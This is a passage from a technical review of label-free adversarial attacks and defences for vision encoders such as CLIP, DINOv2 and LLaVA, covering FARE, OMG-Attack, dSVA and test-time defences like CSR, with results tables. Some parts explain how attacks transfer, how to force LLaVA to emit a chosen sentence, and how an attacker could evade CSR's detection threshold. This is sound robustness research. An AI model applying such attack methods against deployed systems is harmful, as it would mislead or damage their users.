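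A proper test would separately vary whether the reference is the clean image or an augmented view, and whether the gradient comes from the plain image or an average over augmentations. All four combinations would need the same frozen encoder, head, budget and number of gradient computations. Testing each combination on plain, resized and flipped images would show whether a second view adds anything beyond the averaging.

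### FARE: making CLIP robust without labels

A clean-reference attack can also serve as the inner step of a defence. Schlarmann and colleagues use one to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder, in a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). If $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder, kept frozen, and $\phi$ is the copy under training, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

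The attack uses ten steps of PGD to search for the perturbed image $z$ whose features are furthest from the original encoder's features for $x$. Training then moves the features of $z$ back towards those original features. This makes the encoder resist attack and keeps its clean features close to the original ones, so existing systems can switch to the new encoder without retraining. The original encoder stays frozen as a reference, which also prevents collapse, as in the second stage of DeACL.

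DeACL uses cosine similarity, but FARE uses squared distance because a cosine loss would let fine-tuning change the length of CLIP's features arbitrarily. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use these features without normalising them, and were trained on features of a certain length. The exact choice of distance seems to matter less. In a test with a smaller encoder, accuracy under attack on unseen datasets stayed at 21.9% when Manhattan distance replaced squared distance, whereas the same change made a large difference in the RoCL experiments.

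Schlarmann and colleagues also prove why a small feature distance should help with tasks that training never covered. Their proof compares two encoders on the same image, but the argument works for any two feature vectors. If an attack leaves the features at a distance $d$ from the original ones, the cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most

$$\frac{2d}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|}.$$

In zero-shot classification, the winning caption's score can fall by up to $2d/\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|$ and the runner-up's can rise by the same amount. The prediction therefore stays the same if its original lead is more than $4d/\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|$, whatever the classes are. This doesn't guarantee that the prediction for a particular image is robust, because PGD may not find the perturbation with the largest $d$.

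FARE fine-tunes CLIP for two passes through ImageNet without using the labels, which takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues compare it with TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP on the same images but attacks the classification loss, using ImageNet's labels and class names. Both encoders below were trained with a budget of 4/255. The test attacks are two strong versions of PGD that use the correct labels.

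| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, where its labels help. On the other 13 datasets, FARE keeps almost seven points more clean accuracy and is more robust at 2/255.

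FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 is less meaningful, because nearly all of it comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which FARE scores 50.2% and TeCoA 44.0%. FARE's clean accuracy on PCAM is 50.0%, no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both methods score about 31%. When both were trained at 2/255, FARE was 6.5 points behind at the larger test budget (20.5% against 27.0%). So the label-free attack gives better clean accuracy on unseen tasks, but not always more robustness.

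The results for language models are similar. Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA without retraining anything else and averaged its scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The average was 76.2 on clean images and 1.0 under attack at 4/255 with the original CLIP, 65.0 and 26.3 with FARE, and 55.2 and 24.0 with TeCoA. FARE makes LLaVA much harder to disrupt, but an attack still removes more than half of its score.

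An attack that tried to force LLaVA to write a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks, succeeded in all 150 attempts at 4/255 with the original encoder. With FARE, it never succeeded, even after 10,000 steps. This is compatible with the captioning result, because preventing one exact sentence is easier than keeping the captions correct.

### Sim-CLIP: two branches, but not two augmented views

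*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaces FARE's frozen reference with SimSiam's design. The clean image and the attacked image pass through the same encoder, and training raises the cosine similarity of the two outputs. To prevent collapse, the loss at each step treats one output as a constant and adjusts the other to match it, then swaps their roles. Hossain and Imteaj call the two images views, but neither is augmented, so this isn't a two-view attack in the sense used here.

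Sim-CLIP argues that squared distance works poorly in high dimensions because all distances become similar there. That alone can't favour cosine similarity, since the two measures are equivalent for vectors of length 1. The real differences from FARE are that Sim-CLIP ignores vector length and that its loss doesn't tie the encoder to CLIP's original features. By FARE's reasoning, both differences should make Sim-CLIP harder to insert into an existing system.

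Hossain and Imteaj report the opposite. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score on the COCO dataset was higher with Sim-CLIP than with FARE, both on clean images (122.3 versus 119.4) and under attack at 4/255 (90.3 versus 83.5). But Schlarmann and colleagues had measured only 40.9 for FARE under attack at the same budget, also on COCO, so the attack in the Sim-CLIP tests was probably much weaker. A stronger attack might put FARE ahead.

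It is also unclear which attack Sim-CLIP trains on. Hossain and Imteaj call the training unsupervised and say they discard ImageNet's labels, but their printed equation for the attack maximises a cross-entropy loss that contains the true label. If their code follows that equation, Sim-CLIP's attack isn't label-free, and its results can't show whether cosine similarity or squared distance makes the better label-free attack for training.

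## OMG-Attack: a network that learns to produce perturbations without labels

The attacks on DINOv2 and CLIP spend 50 to 250 gradient steps on every image, and they need the encoder each time. An attacker can instead train a second network, called a generator, to produce the perturbations. Let $G_\theta$ be the generator, $f$ the surrogate (the network the attacker has access to) and $D$ a distance between representations. Training then looks for one set of weights that works for all images:

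$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_x\Big[D\big(f(x+G_\theta(x)),\,f(x)\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \|G_\theta(x)\|\le\epsilon .$$

After training, attacking a new image takes a single pass through the generator. The attacker no longer needs gradients or the surrogate.

A generator can't do better on the surrogate than a perfect search for each image, because the search could have found any perturbation the generator produces. The generator may still do better on other networks, because the same weights have to work for every image, which leaves less room to exploit the surrogate's quirks around any one image.

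### From Viewmaker to OMG-Attack

*OMG-ATTACK* (Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano, 2023) adapts its generator from Viewmaker, a network that learns to produce views for self-supervised training. Tamkin, Wu and Goodman designed Viewmaker (*Viewmaker Networks*, 2020) to replace hand-made augmentations, which researchers have to reinvent for each new kind of data.

Viewmaker takes an image and some random noise and outputs a perturbation. Two draws of noise give two views. The encoder and Viewmaker train in alternating steps, with the encoder trained to lower the SimCLR loss and Viewmaker trained to raise it. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe on the resulting encoder reached 84.5% accuracy, against 86.2% with SimCLR's own augmentations, even though Viewmaker can't crop. Random noise of the same size gave 52.0%. For recognising spoken digits, Viewmaker's views gave 93.3%, while the better of two hand-made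 sets of views gave 63.9%.

OMG-Attack keeps the contrastive objective but freezes the encoder, so the generator and the encoder no longer train against each other. The frozen encoder, which serves as the surrogate, is an ordinary classifier, and the attack works on the features of its second-to-last layer. Training the generator therefore needs no labels, although the surrogate itself was trained with them.

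### The losses and the budget

For each image $x$, the generator makes two attacked versions, $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$, from different noise. If $L_{\text{pairs}}$ is the SimCLR loss for a positive pair, with the rest of the batch as negatives, the contrastive part is

$$L_{\text{con}}=L_{\text{pairs}}(x,\hat x_1)+L_{\text{pairs}}(x,\hat x_2)+L_{\text{pairs}}(\hat x_1,\hat x_2).$$

The generator learns to increase this loss. The first two terms make the method a clean-reference attack. The third term adds a two-view attack and keeps the generator from always producing the same perturbation for a given image.

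A discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from attacked ones, takes over as the generator's opponent. It judges small patches separately. If $q$ is the probability it gives that a patch of $\hat x$ is real, the generator minimises

$$L_G=\alpha\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{patches}}\log(1-q)\;-\;\beta\,L_{\text{con}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constant weights. The first term falls as the patches look more real to the discriminator, which trains at the same time to spot them.

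The budget $b$ fixes the average change per value:

$$\delta=b\,\frac{G(x,\eta)}{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|G_i(x,\eta)|},$$

where $\eta$ is the noise and $n$ the number of values in the image. The program then clips the attacked image to the valid range. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 0.015 allows changing all of them by 0.015 or changing 46 of them by 1. Bar Tal and colleagues also tried the usual per-pixel limit, but training failed because the discriminator always recognised the attacked images.

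### What staying on the data manifold means

The "OM" in the name stands for "on-manifold". Loosely, the data manifold is the set of images that look like the training data, a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. Bar Tal and colleagues define it as all images that a perfect classifier would accept as members of some class. In practice, they use the discriminator in place of the perfect classifier.

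Under this definition, a perturbation that turns a 3 into a genuine 8 stays on the manifold, because the result is a valid digit. It would also count as a success, because the success measure records how often the prediction changes, not how often it is wrong. This could happen on MNIST, where the average pixel value is about 0.13 and the budget allows a mean change of 0.3, which is enough to erase one digit and draw another. Bar Tal and colleagues acknowledge that people can see some of the MNIST changes and that these may not be genuine adversarial examples.

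### Transfer to unseen networks

The experiments use MNIST, German traffic signs (43 classes) and photographs of 200 bird species, with perturbation budgets of 0.3, 0.015 and 0.025 respectively. The table gives the share of changed predictions. VMI-FGSM is a multi-step attack designed to transfer well, and AdvGAN is an earlier generator that also trains with a discriminator.

| Network tested | PGD | VMI-FGSM | AdvGAN | OMG-Attack |
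|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: surrogate | 99.9% | 99.9% | 89.3% | 99.4% |
| Digits: ResNet-18 | 70.9% | 73.6% | 72.3% | 89.7% |
| Signs: surrogate | 33.5% | 33.9% | 20.3% | 67.5% |
| Signs: ResNet-50 | 10.7% | 11.8% | 9.0% | 58.9% |
| Birds: surrogate (ResNet-18) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 75.1% | 47.0% |
| Birds: ResNet-50 | 31.1% | 54.2% | 17.6% | 48.3% |
| Birds: WideResNet-50 | 25.1% | 46.0% | 19.9% | 46.8% |

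The traffic-sign result looks too good. PGD follows the surrogate's gradient for each image, so with equal budgets a generator shouldn't change twice as many of that surrogate's predictions. The gap may arise because the baselines have a per-pixel limit, while the generator has a looser limit on the average change. PGD may also have been badly tuned. Bar Tal and colleagues report that the average squared change differed by less than 10% between methods. That would point to bad tuning, because a perturbation concentrated on a few pixels would have a much larger average square.

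On birds, OMG-Attack is half as strong as PGD on the surrogate and about level with VMI-FGSM on the other networks. But it loses no strength in transfer, while VMI-FGSM loses around half. This could mean that the perturbation exploits something all networks learn from the data, or that it damages the image in a way that would lower any network's accuracy, as heavy noise does. A control with random noise of the same size, like the one for Viewmaker, would help to distinguish these explanations.

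OMG-Attack also did better against surrogates retrained on FGSM examples, changing 38.9% of the predictions on birds and 99.3% on digits, compared with 25.4% and 8.4% for the best baseline. The advantage may reflect the narrowness of FGSM training as much as the quality of the attack. None of the five baselines is label-free, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the contrastive loss from the effect of the generator or the budget.

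### Does the manifold explain the transfer?

The main paper doesn't test transfer with $\alpha$ set to zero and the budget unchanged, an ablation that would isolate the manifold's effect. The comparison with AdvGAN can't replace this ablation because AdvGAN also has a discriminator. AdvGAN's poor transfer does show that adding a discriminator isn't enough for good transfer.

Other papers disagree about whether staying close to the data distribution helps adversarial examples transfer between models. *TRS* (2021) argues theoretically that it does, because two accurate classifiers mostly agree where images are common, so an attack that limits the drift from the data distribution should fool both or neither. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that pushing an image out of its original distribution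 makes it hard for every model to classify. A survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), describes work in which adversarial examples from sparse regions of the data transferred better between models trained on the same dataset. Bar Tal and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that their own examples lie in underrepresented regions of the manifold.

Staying on the manifold also weakens an attack. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), PGD had to move an image up to about six times as far when restricted to an approximation of the manifold. At a fixed budget, an on-manifold attack would therefore fail more often on the surrogate, as OMG-Attack does on birds.

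Newer results don't settle the matter. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) samples attacked images from a probability distribution and reports relatively low transfer. It attributes this to the samples gathering where plausible images overlap with the attacked classifier's weaknesses, which another classifier may not share. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) adds a filter that removes off-manifold parts of the perturbation, and reports better transfer across ten existing attacks and 12 unseen networks. This comes closer to the missing ablation, but the filter also removes noise specific to the surrogate, which could improve transfer even if the manifold were irrelevant.

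### Training the surrogate without labels

OMG-Attack needs a finished classifier to train against. In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker has only 20 unlabelled images and no pretrained network. Their surrogate is an autoencoder $F$, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A transformation $T$ rotates the image or shuffles its pieces, and $F$ learns to restore the original.

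With so few images, the autoencoder would soon memorise them. Each training step therefore begins with a one-step attack that makes restoration harder:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le 2/255}\;\big\|F(T(x'))-x\big\|^2 .$$

The autoencoder then learns to restore $x$ from both the attacked and clean versions, and to produce similar internal features for the two. To attack other networks, Malik and colleagues maximise the same restoration error for each image, with a much larger budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. The method uses no generator.

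The table shows the average remaining accuracy of ImageNet classifiers and includes a comparison with an earlier method that trains similar autoencoders without the attack. In the last row, the autoencoder reconstructs a chosen example of the image's class, which requires labels.

| Surrogate's task | Seven convolutional networks: earlier method | Same networks: with attack | Four transformers: earlier method | Same transformers: with attack |
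|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo shuffling | 43.7% | 24.8% | 51.6% | 43.4% |
| Undo rotation | 43.3% | 26.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% |
| Reconstruct a class example | 29.3% | 22.8% | 41.2% | 36.9% |

The label-free surrogates do better against convolutional networks than the earlier method did with labels, but only match it against transformers. Reducing the perturbation budget from 0.1 to 0.08 made the shuffling surrogate's attack considerably weaker, raising accuracy under attack from 24.8% to 39.1%.

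The attack also takes more work than a reader might assume from "twenty images", because attacking 5,000 test images this way requires 250 autoencoders, each trained on the 20 images it will be used to attack.

### Contrasting patches of the same image

In *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, Aich, Li and colleagues (2022) train a generator on photographs that contain several objects. They compare features at individual locations in several middle layers of a surrogate classifier trained with labels.

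Let $u$ be the attacked image's features at one location, $v$ the clean image's features at the same location, and $w_r$ the clean image's features at other locations. The generator raises

$$-\log\frac{\exp(u^\top v/\tau)}{\exp(u^\top v/\tau)+\sum_r\exp(u^\top w_r/\tau)}.$$

This is the same contrastive loss, but it uses other parts of the same photograph instead of other images. In a picture of a cyclist, for example, the attack moves the features of the head away from their clean values and towards those of a wheel. A second term increases the squared distance between the clean and attacked features.

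The method, LPD-Attack, was tested at 10/255 against three earlier generators. GAP and CDA raise a classification loss, while TDA raises the squared feature distance in one hand-picked layer. The figures are average accuracies under attack:

| Training data | Networks tested | GAP | CDA | TDA | LPD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | The surrogates | 55.2% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 52.7% |
| Pascal VOC | ImageNet classifiers | 73.1% | 72.3% | 69.9% | 45.1% |
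| COCO | The surrogates | 41.1% | 40.0% | 34.3% | 34.9% |
| COCO | ImageNet classifiers | 73.3% | 71.9% | 42.4% | 27.5% |

Without an attack, the ImageNet classifiers average about 74%, so GAP and CDA hardly affect them. Pascal VOC has only 20 classes, and a perturbation that makes a classifier confuse them may do little to one with 1,000 different classes. An attack on features doesn't depend on the class list in this way.

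It is less certain how much of the gain comes from contrasting patches, because LPD-Attack also uses several layers, while TDA uses only one. Aich and colleagues find that the patch loss and squared distance work best together, but they test this on Pascal VOC and COCO classifiers, not on ImageNet, where the advantage over TDA is largest.

### Two self-supervised surrogates

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a successor that removes labels from the whole procedure. Wu, Tan and colleagues train a generator called dSVA on ImageNet photographs against two frozen encoders, DINO and MAE. The generator lowers the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features inside the attention layers, with more weight on the patches that receive the most attention. It has no discriminator, and its perturbations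 stay within a standard per-pixel limit of 10/255.

dSVA's average fooling rate across 12 unseen ImageNet classifiers was 79.5%, compared with 65.1% using DINO alone and 66.4% using MAE alone. The best competitor, CDA trained on a supervised transformer, averaged 75.6% but beat dSVA on two of the 12 networks.

These figures also show that a generator can transfer well to a wide range of networks without a term that keeps its images realistic, or close to the manifold. Such a term therefore isn't necessary for transfer, though adding one might still help.

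### Conditions for transfer

Using more than one surrogate has the clearest support, because dSVA gains about 14 points from combining encoders trained on the same photographs in different ways. Wu and colleagues suggest that DINO captures shapes and MAE captures textures, which would explain the gain if true. They also report that either encoder was a better surrogate than a supervised transformer of the same design. This supports using self-supervised surrogates, at least for their attack, but CDA's strong result with the supervised transformer suggests that the advantage depends on the objective.

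There is good evidence that a slightly robust surrogate helps. In Malik and colleagues' rotation test, training the surrogate with a 2/255 attack left the unseen convolutional networks with 26.9% accuracy, while training it with an 8/255 attack left them with 34.0%. Both beat the earlier method, which used no attack in training and left them with 43.3%. A very robust surrogate is harder to fool, so the search on it finds less useful perturbations.

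Evidence that generators transfer better than attacks that search separately for each image's perturbation is mixed. With Wu and colleagues' supervised transformer as the surrogate, the generator CDA scored 75.6%, compared with 54.8% for the best image-by-image attack. But BIA, another generator, scored only 26.1%. The generator's training objective evidently matters more than whether an attack uses a generator.

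These attacks may require a surrogate trained on data similar to the victim's, but few experiments vary the data. In the OMG-Attack and dSVA tests, the surrogate and the unseen networks learned from the same dataset. Malik and colleagues did vary the data, and their results indicate that close similarity is not essential. They trained autoencoders on COCO photographs, paintings or comics and attacked ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 0.08. With the rotation task, paintings worked best, leaving the convolutional networks with 30.5% accuracy, compared with 35.7% for photographs and 39.2% for comics. With the shuffling task, photographs worked slightly better than paintings. There were about twice as many paintings as photographs, so size may have made up for the difference in style.

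None of these conditions guarantees transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) derives conditions on the data under which perturbations that move inputs along the difference between the class averages work on different models. It also constructs a task on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models. RoCL's transfer test adds little evidence either way because it doesn't control for augmentation.

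## Reducing disagreement between views to undo an attack

Defenders can also use a label-free loss. If an image may have been tampered with, a defender can't lower its classification loss without knowing the correct class, but they can make several views of the image and change its pixels to lower the contrastive loss. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) built a defence this way in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*.

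PGD and similar attacks are designed to raise only the classification loss, yet the attacked images also had a higher contrastive loss than clean ones. The defence therefore lowers the contrastive loss, in the hope of restoring the correct prediction.

### The reverse attack

Let $x_a$ be the received image and $L_s$ its contrastive loss. The defence looks for a second perturbation,

$$r=\arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon_v} L_s(x_a+r),$$

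and classifies $x_a+r$. The positive pairs are views of the received image, and the negatives are views of other, randomly chosen images. Since every positive view comes from the attacked image, $L_s$ reflects how consistent that image is with itself, whereas a two-view attack usually compares an attacked view with a clean one.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the image.
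2. Make four views by random cropping and colour distortion, and compute $L_s$.
3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers $L_s$, and clip them to within $\epsilon_v$ of the received image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forty times, then classify the result.

A classifier trained with labels has no projector, so Mao and colleagues add a separate two-layer contrastive network that takes features from the classifier's second-to-last layer as input. They train this network once on clean images with a SimCLR-style loss, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet, and leave the classifier unchanged.

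The limit $\epsilon_v$ is twice the attacker's budget, or 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The original image lies within 8/255 of the attacked one, so a limit of 8/255 would be enough to restore it exactly. With the larger limit, the repaired image can be up to 24/255 from the original.

### Small gains under PGD, large ones under AutoAttack

Mao and colleagues applied the defence to networks that had already been adversarially trained. Of the base networks in the table, Semi-SL also learns from unlabelled images, AWP perturbs the network's weights during training, and FBF is a fast form of adversarial training. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. On ImageNet, the budget is 4/255 and PGD takes 20 steps; on the other datasets, the budget is 8/255 and PGD takes 200 steps.

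| Dataset and base network | PGD, no defence | PGD, with defence | AutoAttack, no defence | AutoAttack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.02% | 57.18% | 53.16% | 60.67% |
| CIFAR-10, Semi-SL | 62.22% | 64.44% | 60.22% | 67.79% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 63.64% | 64.07% | 60.58% | 67.15% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 26.94% | 28.16% | 25.55% | 31.26% |
| SVHN, Semi-SL | 55.29% | 62.12% | 53.61% | 65.50% |
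| ImageNet, FBF | 28.52% | 31.32% | – | – |

The paper's headline gains of 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.8 on SVHN are measured under AutoAttack. Under 200-step PGD, the gains on CIFAR-10 are 0.4 to 2.3 points.

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD without the defence, as expected, but with the defence it leaves higher accuracy than PGD on every network in the table tested against both. This is probably because both attacks target the undefended network without accounting for the second perturbation. AutoAttack is better at finding a change that flips the prediction, but many of its images may lie only just across a decision boundary, where a small further change can flip the prediction back.

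The defence has to run on clean images too, because the defender can't tell which images are adversarial. Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022) measured its effect on CIFAR-10 in *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*. Accuracy under PGD rose from 63.9% to 65.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.7% to 86.6%. Adding two more label-free tasks, predicting an image's rotation and filling in its missing centre, raised clean accuracy to 87.7%. Accuracy under attack went from 65.3% to 65.6%, a change within the reported error of 0.4 points.

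### Does disagreement cause the errors?

The original observation was that attacks on class predictions also tend to raise the contrastive loss. That loss rises when the two views disagree more, but also when they move closer to the negatives, so a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement.

The link may also arise partly because the contrastive network takes the classifier's own features as input. An attack on the classifier changes those features, so the contrastive loss probably changes too. Consistent with this, Mao and colleagues got the largest gains when the contrastive network used the classifier's top layer instead of an earlier one. The loss of a separately trained contrastive encoder might change much less, since Li and colleagues found that labelled attacks transfer poorly between supervised and contrastive networks.

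Even a strong link between disagreement and class errors wouldn't show that raising disagreement causes the errors. A perturbation that pushes an image across a class boundary may also make its crops inconsistent, but a perturbation can also make the crops inconsistent without crossing a boundary. The contrastive attack that Li and colleagues ran on a fixed classifier is a fairly good example of the second case, since most predictions stayed correct.

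The defence itself comes closer to testing cause and effect, because it involves changing the loss and then checking the predictions. PGD reduced the accuracy of a network without adversarial training to 0%, and lowering the contrastive loss brought it back to 34.4%. Replacing the computed perturbation with random noise gave a worse balance of clean and robust accuracy, so the perturbation's direction matters.

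Mao and colleagues found that the defence reduced the average distance to the clean features by only about 10%. It seems to move images back across a nearby decision boundary more than it undoes the attack.

They also offer a theorem that restoring the correct "self-supervised label" raises an upper bound on accuracy, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The theorem also assumes that this label carries class information missing from the attacked image. For a contrastive loss, however, the label only records which views came from the same image, so it is the same for a cat as for a dog.

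### When the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to leave it nothing to repair. Mao and colleagues tested an attack that maximises

$$L_c(x_a,y)-\lambda\,L_s(x_a),$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the contrastive loss low. These are the accuracies of an adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of this attack:

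| $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.40% | 55.41% | 57.81% | 60.80% | 64.58% |
| With defence | 54.59% | 56.75% | 58.67% | 60.81% | 63.68% |

The defence no longer helps at $\lambda=4$ and is slightly harmful at $\lambda=10$. But keeping the contrastive loss low uses up part of the perturbation budget, so the attack changes fewer predictions before the defence is applied. Accuracy with the defence is lowest, at 54.59%, when the attacker ignores the defence. Mao and colleagues call this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker. The pattern was the same with 500 steps.

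The same figures bear on the question of cause. At $\lambda=4$ the attack still fools the network on many images while holding the contrastive loss down, which suggests that class errors don't require much extra disagreement. (The paper doesn't report how low the loss was on those images.)

The trade-off is real for this particular attack, but the attack optimises the image before the repair, while its success depends on the prediction afterwards. An attacker can instead run the defence during the search and increase the classification loss of the repaired image. Mao and colleagues considered a version of this but set it aside because the gradients would be unstable. This is the known problem of obfuscated gradients, which does not show that the defence is robust.

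*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) attacked the defended system with the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. To get around the unstable gradients, it ran the defence as usual but replaced its gradient with a simple approximation, and averaged over the defence's randomness. This reduced the accuracy of the defended Semi-SL network on CIFAR-10 to 58.4%, below the 59.4% the network scored without the defence. Mao and colleagues had reported at least 63.83% for the same defended network under every attack with a per-pixel budget of 8/255. The defence therefore gave no benefit and made each prediction take about 400 times as long. However, this evaluation processed images in batches of 50, while the original used 512, which could matter if the batch supplies the negatives.

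The evaluation also covered a defence by Shi and colleagues that directly minimises the disagreement between two augmented versions of the image. Its accuracy fell to 3.7%. None of the defences in the evaluation significantly improved on an ordinary robust network.

In the same year, Lawhon and colleagues repeated the claim that an attacker who knows about the defence can do no better than standard PGD. They used the attack setup from the 2021 paper, so their result doesn't refute the independent one.

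### Contrastive Spectral Rectification

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR), published in January 2026, applies the idea to CLIP, whose users often lack the resources to retrain it. Its second view is a blurred copy of the image, made with a filter that removes most of the fine detail, or high frequencies, and keeps the broad shapes. The filter changes CLIP's features only a little when the image is clean or has random noise, but it changes them sharply when the image has been attacked, because the perturbation works mostly through fine detail.

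CSR uses this difference to decide whether to act. It computes the cosine similarity between the features of the received image $x$ and those of its blurred copy $x_{\text{low}}$. If the similarity is at least 0.85, it passes the image on unchanged. Otherwise it takes three steps of PGD to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big),$$

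and keeps the best image found along the way.

The first term makes the image agree with its blurred view. The second moves the image away from its starting point, as in a clean-reference attack, but here the starting point is probably an attacked image. At $\delta=0$ the second term has no gradient, so the blurred view alone determines the direction of the first step.

An earlier defence, the test-time counterattack (TTC) of Xing and colleagues, only pushes the features away from where they started. *ATAC* argues that this may not move them towards the correct meaning, much as the TARO paper argued against untargeted attacks. The CSR ablation supports this objection to TTC. On six general image datasets at 1/255, the push alone gave 44.7% robust accuracy, agreement with the blurred view alone gave 51.6%, and both together gave 69.8%.

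CSR is also much faster than the 2021 defence. It raises the time per clean image from 3.4 to 4.2 milliseconds, and an attacked image takes about 26 milliseconds.

### Labelled and label-free attacks on CLIP

The CSR paper tests a labelled and a label-free attack, both with a budget of 4/255 and 50 steps. The labelled attack lowers the similarity between the image and the caption for its correct class, while the label-free attack lowers the similarity between the features of the attacked and clean images. The clean scores match the paper's ImageNet results, so the images presumably come from ImageNet. The paper uses APGD, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, in place of AutoAttack's full set of attacks.

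| Attack | CLIP, no defence | CSR | TTC | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 63.9% | 62.5% | 40.9% | 48.0% |
| Labelled, PGD | 0.0% | 60.3% | 2.7% | 46.2% |
| Labelled, APGD | 0.0% | 60.1% | 0.3% | 45.9% |
| Label-free, PGD | 0.1% | 49.7% | 10.2% | 46.6% |
| Label-free, APGD | 0.0% | 47.6% | 1.6% | 46.0% |

Without a defence, the label-free attack does as much damage as the labelled one. Both leave CLIP with almost no accuracy at this budget, so only a test with a smaller budget could show which is stronger.

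With CSR, accuracy is 10 to 13 points lower under the label-free attack than under the labelled one. The paper doesn't explain this gap, but one of its remarks may. A labelled attack moves the image away from the correct caption, so its direction indicates where the correct answer lies, and pushing the image away from its attacked position moves it back towards that answer. A label-free attack contains no such clue. Neither does a labelled attack that aims at a chosen wrong class, and CSR scored only 45.0% to 46.9% against those.

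The leaked information also makes some results too good. On the scene datasets at 4/255, CSR's average accuracy was 39.8% on clean images and 43.8% under labelled PGD. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the strongest attack on the defended system would hold accuracy to 39.8% or lower. These attacks are therefore far from the worst case.

The perturbations in the CSR tests were probably computed on the original CLIP and then tried on every defence. The FARE results are further evidence of this, since FARE loses at most 2.1 points at 4/255 in those tests, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues measured a loss of 37 points at the same budget on a larger encoder.

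The label-free attack did less damage in segmentation, where it lowered CLIP's score from 37.7 to 20.8. CSR restored the score to 37.5, while TTC raised it only to 21.9.

The paper reports no test against an attack designed with CSR in mind, and that kind of test erased the gains of the 2021 defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a related defence for CLIP, explicitly makes the usual assumption that the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew about CSR could try to keep the image's similarity to its blurred copy above 0.85, so that CSR would pass the image on unchanged.

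That would probably make the attack weaker for a given budget, as in the trade-off that Mao and colleagues described. In the CSR tests, perturbations confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency ones did at 2/255. But an attacker who isn't bound by a per-pixel limit can avoid this problem. When the attack shifted the colours of the whole image, which blurring doesn't undo, CSR's accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 2.2% for CLIP with no defence.
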